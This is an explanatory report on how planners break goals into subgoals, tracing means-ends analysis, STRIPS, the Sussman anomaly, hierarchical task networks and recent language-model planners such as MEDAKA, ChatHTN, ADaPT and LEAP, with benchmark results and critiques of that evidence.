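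MEDAKA differs from GPS mainly in treating a missing number as an unmet precondition. When GPS applied R1 to a formula, it compared the formula with "A and B" to find out what A and B stood for. MEDAKA has the model solve an equation instead.

Li and Kingsford show how a model failed on this problem when a different prompt encouraged it to try things and backtrack. It poured 1 litre from vessel 2 and half a litre from each of the others. This gave the right volume but the wrong mixture, with 20% A instead of 13.43%. The model added a little more from vessels 2 and 1, then poured out 0.2 litres of the mixture. This restored the volume but couldn't correct the proportions, because the liquid poured out had the same composition as the liquid left behind.

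A planner could in principle guess the amounts by trying every multiple of a tenth of a litre up to 2 litres for each vessel. The program that checks the plans allows an error of 0.05 litres, so pours of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 litres from vessels 2, 1 and 3 would pass. But with 20 amounts for each of three vessels, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations to consider, and the number grows quickly as vessels are added, whereas the derivation takes three short calculations.

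MEDAKA instructs the model to repeat the following steps:

1. List all the differences between the current state and the goal.
2. Pick one, and propose an action that would reduce it.
3. Check whether the action's preconditions are met and all its numbers are known. If not, make whatever is missing a subgoal, and derive it.
4. Commit to the action, and write out the complete new state, including the vessels that haven't changed.

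The model does all this in a single answer. No separate program keeps the list of subgoals or checks the arithmetic along the way.

### How well MEDAKA worked

LiquidWorld has 189 problems. In the 136 that Li and Kingsford call linear, the planner can pour directly from source to target and find the volumes by solving linear equations. In the 53 nonlinear problems, the liquids have to pass through an intermediate vessel. The planner must choose both what to mix there and how much of the mixture to pour out, so the equations multiply one unknown by another.

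Li and Kingsford tried seven models, with three runs per problem, and compared MEDAKA with two other prompts. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step. AoT+ (Algorithm of Thoughts plus) has it explore different paths, restate the current state periodically and backtrack when a path looks unpromising. The table gives the percentage of runs that produced a correct plan.

| Model | All: chain-of-thought | All: AoT+ | All: MEDAKA | Nonlinear: chain-of-thought | Nonlinear: AoT+ | Nonlinear: MEDAKA |
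|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 94.5 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 28.9 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 19.8 | 36.9 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 17.6 | 40.6 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 55.7 | 52.7 | 61.0 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 26.3 | 23.8 | 30.5 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 11.9 |

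MEDAKA had the best overall score for six of the models and tied with AoT+ for GPT-5.4. The models improved on different kinds of problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already solved 95.1% of the linear problems with chain-of-thought prompting, so about nine-tenths of its improvement came from the nonlinear ones. Llama 3.3 70B improved only on the linear problems, from 31.1% to 50.5%.

Li and Kingsford conclude that the prompt brings out abilities the stronger models already have, and that the open-weight models lack the ability to solve nonlinear problems. The figures fit this explanation, but they come from only three prompts, and a different format might suit the smaller models better.

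The prompts differ in more than their use of means-ends analysis. MEDAKA's prompt includes instructions to work out what each source contributes per unit, set up equations and solve them. The AoT+ prompt lacks these instructions, and its worked example includes an attempt to pour 4 litres out of a vessel that holds 1. Some of MEDAKA's advantage may come from the instructions to use algebra.

In an ablation, Li and Kingsford removed one part of the prompt at a time. Without the instructions for breaking a goal into subgoals, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 94.5% to 91.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 82.0% to 75.1%. Without the instructions for tracking the state, which include all the advice on calculation, the models' scores fell to 90.5% and 76.0%, respectively.

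For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a prompt without goal decomposition kept most of the improvement over chain-of-thought prompting. Decomposition mattered more for Gemini 3 Flash, especially on the nonlinear problems, where removing it cut the score from 50.9% to 28.9%. The two parts seem to overlap, in that either one alone gives a strong model most of the gain. There is therefore good evidence that means-ends analysis helps, but its own share of the gain is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

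MEDAKA also uses more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Its typical answer, including the prompt, used 1.8 to 3.8 times as many as chain-of-thought prompting. To allow for this, Li and Kingsford compared one MEDAKA attempt with three chain-of-thought attempts, which counted as a success if any of the three was correct. MEDAKA still did better for four of the seven models, though not for GPT-5.4, which scored 78.5% with MEDAKA and 82.0% with three chain-of-thought attempts.

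That comparison is less demanding than it looks because Li and Kingsford set the models' randomness to its lowest level, so repeated attempts could turn out much alike. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 1.6 points from three attempts instead of one, and might have gained more if the attempts had been more varied.

Li and Kingsford turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, so that it wouldn't override the prompts. The results therefore don't show what MEDAKA would add to a model that already reasons this way. They also aren't an argument for using this method to plan real laboratory work, because a standard linear-programming solver can solve the linear problems exactly. Li and Kingsford used one to make sure that those problems had solutions.

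LiquidWorld is also much simpler than most environments where an agent might work. Every pour has exactly the effect the equations predict, and the model is given the contents of every vessel at the start. It produces its whole plan in one turn and never has to revise it because of an unexpected event. Because there is only one type of action, the model also has little need to work out which operator suits which difference, which GPS did with its table of connections.

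## How means-ends analysis builds an AND/OR tree, and where the two differ

The goals that GPS sets up can serve as the nodes of an AND/OR tree. To reduce a difference, GPS needs only one operator that works, so a reduce goal is an OR node with a child for each relevant operator. To apply an operator, GPS has to satisfy all its preconditions, so an apply goal is an AND node. A transform goal is an AND node too, because GPS has to reduce one difference and then transform the result into the target.

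The logic proof fits this pattern. Under Goal 6, which was to change a connective, GPS tried R5 and R6 and needed only one of them. Under Goal 5 it needed both a reduce goal (Goal 6) and a transform goal (Goal 12).

### Rebuilding the Lyon tree

Suppose the traveller knows five operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride the train | Have a ticket, be at the station | In Lyon | At the station |
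| Drive to Lyon | Have the use of a car | In Lyon | At home |
| Buy a ticket | None | Have a ticket | Nothing |
| Walk to the station | Be at home | At the station | At home |
| Borrow the neighbour's car | Be at home | Have the use of a car | Nothing |

She is at home, with no ticket and no car. Means-ends analysis builds the tree like this:

1. Riding the train and driving both reduce the distance to Lyon, so the root is an OR node with two children.
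2. Riding the train has two unmet preconditions, which become subgoals. Together with the ride itself, they form the AND node "Go by train".
3. Buying a ticket achieves one subgoal and walking achieves the other. Neither operator has an unmet precondition, so the branch ends there.
4. If the train branch fails, return to the root and do the same for driving, which leads to borrowing the car.

This gives the Lyon tree from the start of the report, but without the deadline. Nothing in the table concerns time, so means-ends analysis would accept a train that arrives at two in the afternoon. To rule that train out, someone would have to add lateness to the table as another type of difference.

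The tree also depends on the starting point. If the traveller already had a ticket, step 2 would find only one unmet precondition, and "Have a ticket" would not appear in the tree. A program that works from written rules creates that subgoal anyway and then finds that it is already true.

### STRIPS and its operator descriptions

For GPS, a programmer had to write the table that connects differences to operators. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, derives these connections from descriptions of the operators. Nilsson and Fikes designed it for a robot that moves around and pushes objects (*STRIPS*, 1970). Each operator has preconditions, an *add list* of statements that it makes true, and a *delete list* of statements that may no longer hold. These lists are the last two columns of the Lyon table.

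STRIPS represents a situation as a set of logical statements and tries to prove the goal from them. If the proof fails, the unfinished part serves as the difference. STRIPS then searches for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and makes that operator's preconditions the next goal. Describing what an operator does therefore also supplies its entry in the table of connections.

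In Nilsson and Fikes's worked example, the robot is at place a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS starts with C. The robot must be at c to push it, so STRIPS plans for the robot to go there and push C to a place not yet chosen. To push B, the robot must be at b. Since the robot ends up wherever it pushes C, STRIPS chooses b as that place. The plan has three actions: go to c, push C to b, and push B to k. If STRIPS had planned for the two boxes separately and joined the plans, the robot might have needed a fourth action to get from C to B.

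STRIPS can find this shortcut because each node in its search tree holds a complete situation and a list of goals still to achieve. The tree branches only where there are alternative operators. The list holds the subgoals that would be children of an AND node in an AND/OR tree, and STRIPS works on them in order, starting each one from the situation that results from achieving the previous one.

### Order and independence

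Means-ends analysis is one way to generate the subgoals that an AND/OR tree records, but SAINT used another. It split the integral of z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²) into three because the integrand was a sum, without having to compare a current state with a target. It could also integrate the three terms in any order, because solving one integral doesn't affect the others.

The subgoals of GPS affect one another. When GPS transforms A into B, the second child of the goal starts from the changed object A′, which doesn't exist until GPS has solved the first child. The AND nodes of a plain AND/OR tree show which subgoals a plan needs but don't record this dependence. A program that solves each subgoal from the original situation treats them as independent.

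Gerald Sussman called this the *linear assumption*. According to Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, it means that a program can achieve the subgoals one after another in any order. The assumption is useful because ten actions have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. A program can't examine them all, so it may as well start with one and fix any problems that arise. In Cohen's example, a painter who has to paint a ladder and a ceiling, and starts with the ladder, has nothing to stand on to paint the ceiling.

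Reversing the order solves the ladder problem, but it doesn't always help.

### The Sussman anomaly

Three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C is on A, and B is by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. This problem became known as the Sussman anomaly because Sussman used it in his thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973).

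Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, follows STRIPS through the problem. It takes "A on B" first:

| Move | A on B? | B on C? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No |
| 1. C onto the table, to clear A | No | No |
| 2. A onto B | Yes | No |
| 3. A onto the table, to clear B | No | No |
| 4. B onto C | No | Yes |
| 5. A onto B again | Yes | Yes |

Move 3 undoes move 2. Starting with "B on C" is no better. C is still on top of A, so the robot has to take B off again before it can reach A.

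The best plan has three moves: C onto the table, B onto C, A onto B. Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the first and last moves serve "A on B" and the middle one serves "B on C". A program that finishes one goal before starting the other cannot find this plan.

The AND/OR tree for the problem already contains the right actions:

- A on B and B on C (AND)
  - A on B (OR)
    - Put A on B (AND)
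      - A is clear (OR)
        - Move C onto the table (action)
      - Move A onto B (action)
  - B on C (OR)
    - Move B onto C (action)

B and C are clear at the start, so they need no further subgoals. The three leaves are the three moves of the best plan. The mistake comes from completing one branch before starting the other, in either order.

According to lecture notes from UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County), classic STRIPS couldn't handle this problem. Tate's trace shows more precisely that STRIPS finds a plan, but not the short one. In *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, Nau (1993) concludes that the anomaly wouldn't matter to anyone who didn't care about plan quality.

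That is true of blocks, because a robot can always take a tower apart again, but it isn't true of every problem. Tate also mentions the task of swapping the values in two registers, or storage cells, of a computer. Suppose register x holds 1 and register y holds 2. Copying y into x achieves the first goal but overwrites the 1, so both registers hold 2. Starting with the other goal loses the 2 instead. A working plan copies x into a spare register, then y into x, and then the spare into y. The first and last steps serve one goal and the middle step serves the other, as in the Sussman anomaly, but here a program that finishes one goal at a time finds no plan.

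### A shared budget

Suppose the traveller wants to stay overnight in Lyon and has €110 for the ticket and the room. A fast train costs €80 and a slow one €50. A hotel room costs €60 and a hostel bed €40. Each option is affordable on its own, so a planner using a plain tree can mark "Have a ticket" as solved by the fast train and "Have a room" as solved by the hotel, even though together they cost €140, which is more than the traveller has.

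Reordering the purchases doesn't help, since the total is the same. The traveller must choose differently at one of the OR nodes, and the right choice depends on what she does in the other branch. Of the four combinations, only the two with the slow train fit the budget.

Means-ends analysis detects the problem sooner if the state includes her money. After paying for the fast train she has €30 left, which is not enough for any room, so she goes back to the choice of train. She could also make the subgoals independent by setting a limit on each, for example €60 for the ticket and €50 for the room. But these limits would rule out the slow train with the hotel, which she can afford.

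Subgoals can also reduce the work needed for each other. In an example that Nau takes from an earlier book, John lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, and the shops are a mile apart. Separate round trips for bread and milk would total eight miles, but one trip to both shops is only five. A program that plans the errands separately and adds up the distances overestimates the total by three miles.

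### When the difference has to grow

Now suppose that A is on B, B is on C, and a fourth block, D, is on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on D. Only one condition is unmet at the start, because A is already on B. But B can't move while A is on top of it, so the robot has to put A on the table, move B onto D, and put A back on B. The number of unmet conditions goes from one to two, then to one, then to zero, so a program that accepted only moves that reduced this number couldn't make the first move.

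Means-ends analysis can find the plan because it can measure an action against a subgoal instead of the main goal. B must be clear before it can be moved, and taking A off reduces the difference between the current state and that subgoal. This leaves one more condition of the main goal unmet at the top of the tree, which doesn't matter as long as the program later checks the main goal again.

The register problem is harder for means-ends analysis because copying x into the spare register reduces no difference visible at the start. The value 1 is already in x, and a program can copy it straight into y. The program can identify the need to save the value only by considering that achieving the other goal will overwrite x.

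Nau classes the block problem as a *deadlock*, in which at least one block has to move out of the way before it can go to its final position. When several deadlocks overlap, a planner has to choose which blocks to move aside, and moving one may resolve more deadlocks than moving another. Naresh Gupta and Nau proved that this choice makes finding the shortest plan NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem. Without deadlocks, a simple step-by-step method finds a shortest plan even when the problem contains interactions like the one in the Sussman anomaly, so those interactions aren't the main source of difficulty in block problems.

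### Protecting goals and changing their order

Sussman's program HACKER checks for steps that undo earlier work. In *Teaching of Procedures* (Sussman, 1973), the blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and HACKER has to build the same tower. It puts A on B and marks that goal as protected. To move B onto C, it would have to take A off, which violates the protection. HACKER determines that the violation is unavoidable in this order and rewrites its procedure to put B on C first.

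This is enough when one of the two orders works. In the Sussman anomaly, both orders violate a protected goal, and Tate reports that HACKER then allows the violation and gets the same result as STRIPS.

Tate's program, INTERPLAN, uses the violation to decide what to try next. It first reverses the two goals, as HACKER does. When clearing A then undoes "B on C", INTERPLAN moves "A is clear" from under "A on B" to ahead of both goals. Achieving "A is clear", "B on C" and "A on B" in that order gives the three-move plan. INTERPLAN still starts with the linear assumption, which Tate calls a very powerful heuristic, and drops it only where the problem contradicts it.

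### Leaving the order open

A planner can also avoid choosing an order until it has a reason to. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) represents a plan as a set of actions in which only some pairs have a fixed order. This is called partial-order planning. For example, the traveller must buy a ticket and reach the station before she boards the train, but the plan can leave open which of those two she does first.

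Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, gives two reasons to put one action before another. The first action may achieve a condition that the second needs, or one of them may interfere with an important effect of another. Both kinds of reason apply to the three actions in the tree for the Sussman anomaly:

- C must go onto the table before A goes onto B, because A has to be clear.
- C must go onto the table before B goes onto C, because C can't move with B on top of it.
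- B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because B can't move with A on top of it.

Only one order satisfies all three constraints, and it is the best plan. The planner never has to build a tower and take it down again.

Ordering constraints are fairly easy to add to an AND/OR tree as links between actions in different branches. But they don't solve the shared budget problem, and they help with the registers only after the planner has introduced a spare one. In both cases, the planner has to reconsider which actions belong in the plan.

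### Solving the critical preconditions first

STRIPS treats all unmet preconditions alike, so it may plan how to reach the station before checking whether the train is full. ABSTRIPS, an extension of STRIPS, plans for the critical preconditions first and ignores the details until later. In Cohen's example of buying a piano, the planner first plans to locate a piano, get the money and buy it, and only later plans the drive to the store.

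In the Lyon example, having a ticket could be treated as critical and being at the station as a detail. The first plan would then be to buy a ticket and ride the train. If no tickets are left, the traveller can drop this plan before planning the walk to the station. If tickets are available, a second round of planning adds the walk before the ride.

A precondition counts as a detail if the planner can find a way to meet it once it has a plan for the critical preconditions. GPS had an earlier version of this idea. According to Cohen, GPS could replace all the logical connectives in a problem with a single symbol, solve the simpler problem, and use the solution as a guide to the original.

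"Hierarchical" can mean that a planner produces nested subgoals or that it represents the plan at several levels of detail. STRIPS produces nested subgoals, but Cohen classes it as nonhierarchical because it has only one version of the plan, at full detail. ABSTRIPS has several versions, from a rough outline to a complete plan. An AND/OR tree is hierarchical in the first sense, and whether it is also hierarchical in the second depends on how a program builds it.

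ABSTRIPS reduces search only if the details are minor. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* shows that the method assumes the details are independent, and that it can make planning slower when they aren't. Suppose the traveller has half an hour before the train leaves, and has left both packing and walking to the station as details. Each takes 20 minutes, so she doesn't have time for both, but she discovers this only after completing the outline.

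### Do today's agents use means-ends analysis?

Lobo and colleagues cite means-ends analysis as a motivation for their web agent, and its trees look much like those GPS would produce, though different procedures can produce the same tree. In the coffee-filter task, the agent needs a search and a price filter. Means-ends analysis could generate both subgoals by comparing the page with the goal, adding a search when the page has no results and a filter when the results include items at every price. A language model could generate the same subgoals from its memory of how people shop online, without making that comparison.

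The agent expands its tree by prompting a language model with summaries of the agent's progress and observations. The model classifies the current node and generates subgoals, strategies or a browser action as its children. It ranks alternative strategies by how likely they are to succeed. The agent has no explicit list of differences and no operator descriptions with preconditions. Lobo and colleagues argue that complete operator descriptions are unavailable for the web.

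The model's learned knowledge replaces GPS's table of connections. It covers far more situations than a programmer could write down, but nobody can read through it and correct an entry. The web agent also has no equivalent of GPS's ranking test for new subgoals, although it prunes branches that turn out to be irrelevant.

After the agent has acted, the model checks a finished AND node against its objective. If the node fails, the model can add or change its children. This repair step is the part of the agent closest to means-ends analysis, because the new subgoals respond to something missing. GPS compares the current state with the goal before it chooses its first operator.

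The summaries might still lead the model to compare the page with the goal without writing the difference down. One could test this by giving the agent the same task from different starting pages. If it began on a page that already listed coffee filters, means-ends analysis would leave out the search, while an agent following a remembered routine might search again. This wouldn't reveal how the model arrives at its subgoals, but it would show whether they depend on the current state in the way means-ends analysis requires.

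Some language-model planners are closer to GPS. MEDAKA prompts the model to list the differences and derive whatever an action still needs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes the Modular Agentic Planner, which uses separate language-model modules to break down the task, propose actions, predict the next state and watch for errors. Predicting the next state lets a planner check an action against the goal before carrying it out. But Liu and colleagues trace the modules to theories of the prefrontal cortex, and a planner that predicts states doesn't necessarily choose actions to reduce a difference.

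Lobo and colleagues' agent therefore seems to use the kind of tree that means-ends analysis produces, with a looser method of finding subgoals. The agent also faces the same interactions between subgoals as the early planners, and it doesn't revisit a node that has succeeded. If the agent sets a price filter and a later search clears it, the filter's node stays marked as successful, much as STRIPS didn't detect that it had undone a subgoal when it took A off B. The agent is most likely to catch the mistake in the check on the parent node, after all the children have finished.

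## Where decompositions come from and how to check them

Means-ends analysis derives its decompositions from descriptions of what each operator requires and does. Where nobody has such descriptions, as on the web, people can write the decompositions in advance, but this takes a lot of work. A language model can instead propose them when the planner needs them, though its proposals need a lot of checking.

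### Methods written in advance

In a *hierarchical task network*, or HTN, people write down how to break up each task before planning begins. Planners of this kind were in practical use for many years before Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, worked out their formal properties. The main terms are:

- A *task* is something to do. It can be to bring about a condition, such as being in New York, or to carry out an activity, such as making a round trip there.
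- A *primitive action* is a task that needs no further breaking down. It has preconditions and effects, like a STRIPS operator.
- A *method* is one way to carry out a larger task. It lists smaller tasks, with constraints on their order and on what must be true before, between or after them.

The planner picks a non-primitive task, replaces it with the smaller tasks from one of that task's methods, and repeats this until only primitive actions remain. It then looks for an order of these actions that satisfies all the constraints. In an AND/OR tree, each non-primitive task is an OR node, each of its methods is an AND node, and the primitive actions are the leaves.

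Whoever writes the methods also decides which plans are acceptable. Suppose someone who can't drive needs to be in New York. Means-ends analysis might choose driving, find that a licence is an unmet precondition, and plan driving lessons. In an HTN, the method writer can restrict the driving method to people who already have a licence. STRIPS accepts any sequence of actions that achieves the goal, whereas an HTN planner accepts only sequences that its methods can produce.

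### What the methods can express

A program can translate any STRIPS problem into an HTN problem. For each effect of each operator, it writes a method that lists the operator's preconditions as goals, followed by the action. For "Ride the train", this gives "have a ticket, be at the station, ride the train", which is the train branch of the Lyon tree.

The reverse isn't always possible, and Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS-style planning. For example, suppose the task "move the crates" has two methods:

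- load a crate, then unload a crate
- load a crate, move the crates, then unload a crate

The second method contains the task itself, so the planner can use it any number of times. Every resulting plan has some number of loads followed by the same number of unloads. A STRIPS-style planner can't enforce this for an unlimited number of crates, because its fixed set of statements can distinguish only finitely many situations. If the number of crates has a known limit, such as 50, a person could add a statement for each possible count, so the difference matters less in practice.

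The extra expressiveness makes HTN planning *undecidable* in general, which means that no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't. STRIPS-style planning avoids this because the planner can cut out any loop that returns to an earlier situation, which leaves only finitely many plans to examine. An HTN planner can't always do this, because the loop may be part of the task, as in a round trip.

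Undecidability arises when the steps of different tasks can interleave, as they do in the best plan for the Sussman anomaly. Erol and colleagues found two kinds of restriction that remove it. The first forbids a task from reappearing beneath itself, which limits the depth of the tree. This suits manufacturing, where products are made of components and components are made of parts. The second fixes the order of all the tasks, so that each finishes before the next begins. Even with a fixed order, planning without variables is EXPTIME-complete, according to *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A practical planner therefore needs a limit on depth or time, and a plan may still exist even if the planner reaches that limit without finding one.

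### Filling the gaps with a language model

An HTN planner gets stuck if it reaches a task with no applicable method. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) calls the need for a complete and correct set of methods a major stumbling block to using these planners. ChatHTN, the planner the paper builds on, uses written methods where it has them and queries ChatGPT when none applies.

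*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) gives the example of sending a package to another city by truck, plane and truck. The planner has methods for transport by truck but not by plane, so it prompts ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive actions, giving it the task, its intended effect, the current state and the available actions.

The answer can be wrong in two ways. An action may be impossible in the current state, in which case the planner rejects the sequence as it would any other impossible sequence. Or the actions may all be possible but fail to accomplish the task, for example by flying the plane to the right airport without the package. To catch this second error, ChatHTN adds a *verifier task* after every decomposition, which is an action that changes nothing and has the parent task's intended effect as its precondition. If the package isn't at its destination, the planner can't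 apply the verifier and has to try something else.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to need verifiers after the handwritten methods too. Handwritten methods that had always worked together could produce faulty plans when combined with ChatGPT's decompositions. A correct method may rely on unstated assumptions about what the other methods do.

The tests of ChatHTN covered one problem in each of three settings: package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue. With methods removed, ChatHTN still found a plan within five attempts, although one gap in the top-level delivery task took all five. When a version of each problem was made unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, and the verifiers rejected them. These tests are small, but the plans' correctness doesn't depend on them. Any plan ChatHTN returns achieves its tasks, as long as the action descriptions are accurate.

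Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended the planner to keep each decomposition that passes verification as a new method. To find out when the method applies, the program works backward from the intended effect. At each action, it removes whatever the action makes true and adds whatever the action requires. For the plan "buy a ticket, walk to the station, ride the train", this gives:

| Point in the plan | What must be true |
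|---|---|
| After the ride | In Lyon |
| Before the ride | Have a ticket, at the station |
| Before the walk | Have a ticket, at home |
| Before buying the ticket | At home |

The new method therefore applies whenever the traveller is at home. The program also replaces names with variables, so it can later reuse a decomposition for rescuing Maria by drone to rescue John. In tests on two kinds of problem, the extended planner called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems. A call to ChatGPT takes several seconds, whereas applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

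### Decompositions proposed on request

ADaPT (As-Needed Decomposition and Planning for complex Tasks; Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gets its decompositions from a language model instead of written methods. The model first attempts the whole task. If the model's output reports failure, the program uses a second prompt to get a short plan, usually three to five steps joined by "AND" or "OR". It then treats each step in the same way, down to a fixed maximum depth.

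For example, the task might be to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. If the direct attempt fails, the plan is to find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. If finding a mug fails too, the model splits that step into looking on the countertop or in the cabinet. It's hard to know beforehand whether this second split will be needed, because the mug could be in the first place the agent looks.

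Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and a game about crafting items from recipes (TextCraft). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| | Direct attempt only | One fixed plan at the start | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 43.3 | 43.3 | 71.6 |
| WebShop | 32.0 | 17.0 | 44.0 |
| TextCraft | 19.0 | 27.0 | 52.0 |

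A fixed plan did worse than no plan on WebShop, so splitting a task doesn't always help. ADaPT split harder tasks further. When it succeeded, it used an average of 1.9 levels of decomposition for recipes of depth two and 2.8 for recipes of depth three. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and current models could do many of these tasks directly. Under ADaPT's rule, a stronger model would decompose less often.

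*HyperTree Planning* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model but still resembles an HTN, because it gives the model a fixed set of rules for each type of problem. For travel, one rule splits a plan into transportation, accommodation, attractions and dining. Another splits the accommodation in each city into cost, house rules, room type and minimum stay. The model chooses which part to expand and fills in the cities, but it doesn't invent the general structure.

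One of the travel rules splits a journey between two cities into self-driving, taxi and flight. These are alternatives, but the rule has the same form as the one that splits a plan into parts. The outline therefore keeps all three, and the model compares them later. In a printed example, it rejects self-driving because the user doesn't want it, then chooses a flight for $290 over a taxi for $1,253. The outline works as a list of things to consider, but a program that treated every group of children as an AND node would book all three.

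On 180 trip-planning requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced an acceptable plan 36.1% of the time with HyperTree Planning and 5.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. Without the step that divides tasks into parts, HyperTree Planning's score fell to 7.2%. However, the rules also include constraints that the benchmark tests, such as minimum stays. Some of the gain may come from giving the model these constraints, and a person had to know which ones to include.

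| Source of decompositions | What people have to supply |
|---|---|
| Means-ends analysis | Operators with their preconditions and effects |
| Hierarchical task network | Operators, and methods for every task and situation |
| ChatHTN | Operators, the intended effect of each task, and some methods |
| HyperTree Planning | General rules for each type of problem |
| ADaPT | Prompts, and examples of basic skills |

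Hierarchical task networks require the most writing and ADaPT the least. But without descriptions of the operators, a program has little to check a proposed decomposition against.

### Checking whether the subgoals suffice

A proposed decomposition raises four questions:

1. Would achieving all the children achieve the parent?
2. Is each child easier than the parent?
3. Has the same subgoal occurred before?
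4. Is the goal small enough to attempt directly?

LEAP (LLM-in-Lean Environment Agentic Prover; Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) deals with all four. It uses a general-purpose language model to prove theorems in Lean, the proof checker that LEVER also uses. Its goals are OR nodes and its decompositions are AND nodes.

LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, the model drafts a plan in ordinary language that reduces the goal to several *lemmas*, or supporting theorems. It then translates the plan into a *proof sketch*, a Lean proof that assumes the lemmas. Lean accepts placeholders for missing proofs, but LEAP allows them only for the lemmas, not in the main argument. If Lean accepts the sketch, proving the lemmas proves the goal.

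A small example shows how much this check covers. Suppose the goal is to prove that n²(n² − 1) is divisible by 12 for every whole number n. Here are four possible decompositions:

| Lemmas to prove, for every n | Do they suffice? | Do they help? |
|---|---|---|
| n²(n² − 1) is divisible by 3, and it is divisible by 4 | Yes | Yes |
| n²(n² − 1) is divisible by 2, and it is divisible by 6 | No, since 6 is divisible by both but not by 12 | No |
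| n² − 1 is divisible by 12 | Yes | No, since it is false when n is 2 |
| n⁴ − n² is divisible by 12 | Yes | No, since it is the same problem multiplied out |

The lemmas in the second row are true, but they aren't enough to prove the goal. Lean would accept sketches based on the other three rows, including the one with a false lemma, because it checks only the step from the lemmas to the goal. Gelernter's geometry program used its diagram to reject false subgoals, and trying a few small numbers would do the same here.

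### Checking whether they are easier

GPS rejected a new subgoal if its difference ranked at least as difficult as an earlier subgoal's. Nobody has such a ranking for mathematics in general, so LEAP uses a second language-model prompt as a reviewer. The reviewer judges whether the lemmas are relevant, make the problem easier, and offer a plausible route to a proof. If it rejects the decomposition, LEAP looks for another.

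Kung and colleagues print an example of what happened without the reviewer. The problem concerned two collections of permutations, named PermsA and PermsB in the Lean code. In simplified form, the chain of goals was:

- Prove that PermsA and PermsB have the same size.
  - Prove this with both definitions written out in full.
    - Prove that PermsA and PermsB have the same size.

Each statement follows logically from the one below it, but the last goal is identical to the first except for its name. LEAP treated it as new and repeated the pattern until it used up its search budget.

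The Geometry Theorem Machine's check for repeated ancestors could have caught this case, as long as it ignored the names. The middle goal is harder to catch because it restates the first in different words, and writing out a definition is sometimes the right move. A reviewer is more useful for judging whether it is.

The evidence that the reviewer helps comes from one problem, A5 from the 2025 Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates. LEAP solved it in two attempts with the reviewer and failed all eight attempts without it. If the reviewer made no difference and LEAP had a one-in-ten chance on each attempt, it would succeed within two attempts 19% of the time and fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so both would happen about 8% of the time. The result therefore favours the reviewer, but not overwhelmingly. Kung and colleagues also chose A5 because it was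 especially hard, so the reviewer may matter less on ordinary problems.

### Checking for repeats and sharing results

Repeating a goal on another branch can be useful. LEAP stores its goals in an AND/OR graph, so it can prove a lemma once and use it on every branch that needs it. Before adding a decomposition, it checks that the new links don't create a cycle.

When LEAP drafts a decomposition, it can also propose lemmas that the current proof doesn't need but later proofs might. These lemmas stay in the graph, where any branch can use them.

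Kung and colleagues compared LEAP with a version that kept a plain tree and couldn't share lemmas between branches. They tested both on Lean-IMO-Bench, which has 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad at each of two levels.

| | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 73.3% (22 problems) | 83.3% (25 problems) |
| Advanced set | 40.0% (12 problems) | 56.7% (17 problems) |

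The graph version solved eight more of the 60 problems. Four of those eight were in advanced algebra and number theory, where it solved every problem. With so few problems, luck could explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of planning ahead from the benefit of avoiding repeated work.

Stein and colleagues judged that sharing is often not worth the trouble for a search that follows one branch at a time. LEAP searches this way and still seems to benefit from sharing, probably because its subgoals take more work to solve. In a textbook search, solving a small subgoal twice may take no longer than looking it up, but a language model can need many attempts to prove a lemma.

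Sharing is also safer in mathematics than elsewhere, because a proved lemma stays true. A condition such as "be at the station" can be true in the morning and false by noon. An agent acting in the world can reuse a method for reaching the station, as Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner does, but it has to check again whether it is at the station.

### Deciding whether to attempt the goal directly

ADaPT and LEAP both answer the fourth question by having the program try to achieve a goal before splitting it. The program then doesn't need to estimate difficulty in advance, and it doesn't split goals it can already achieve.

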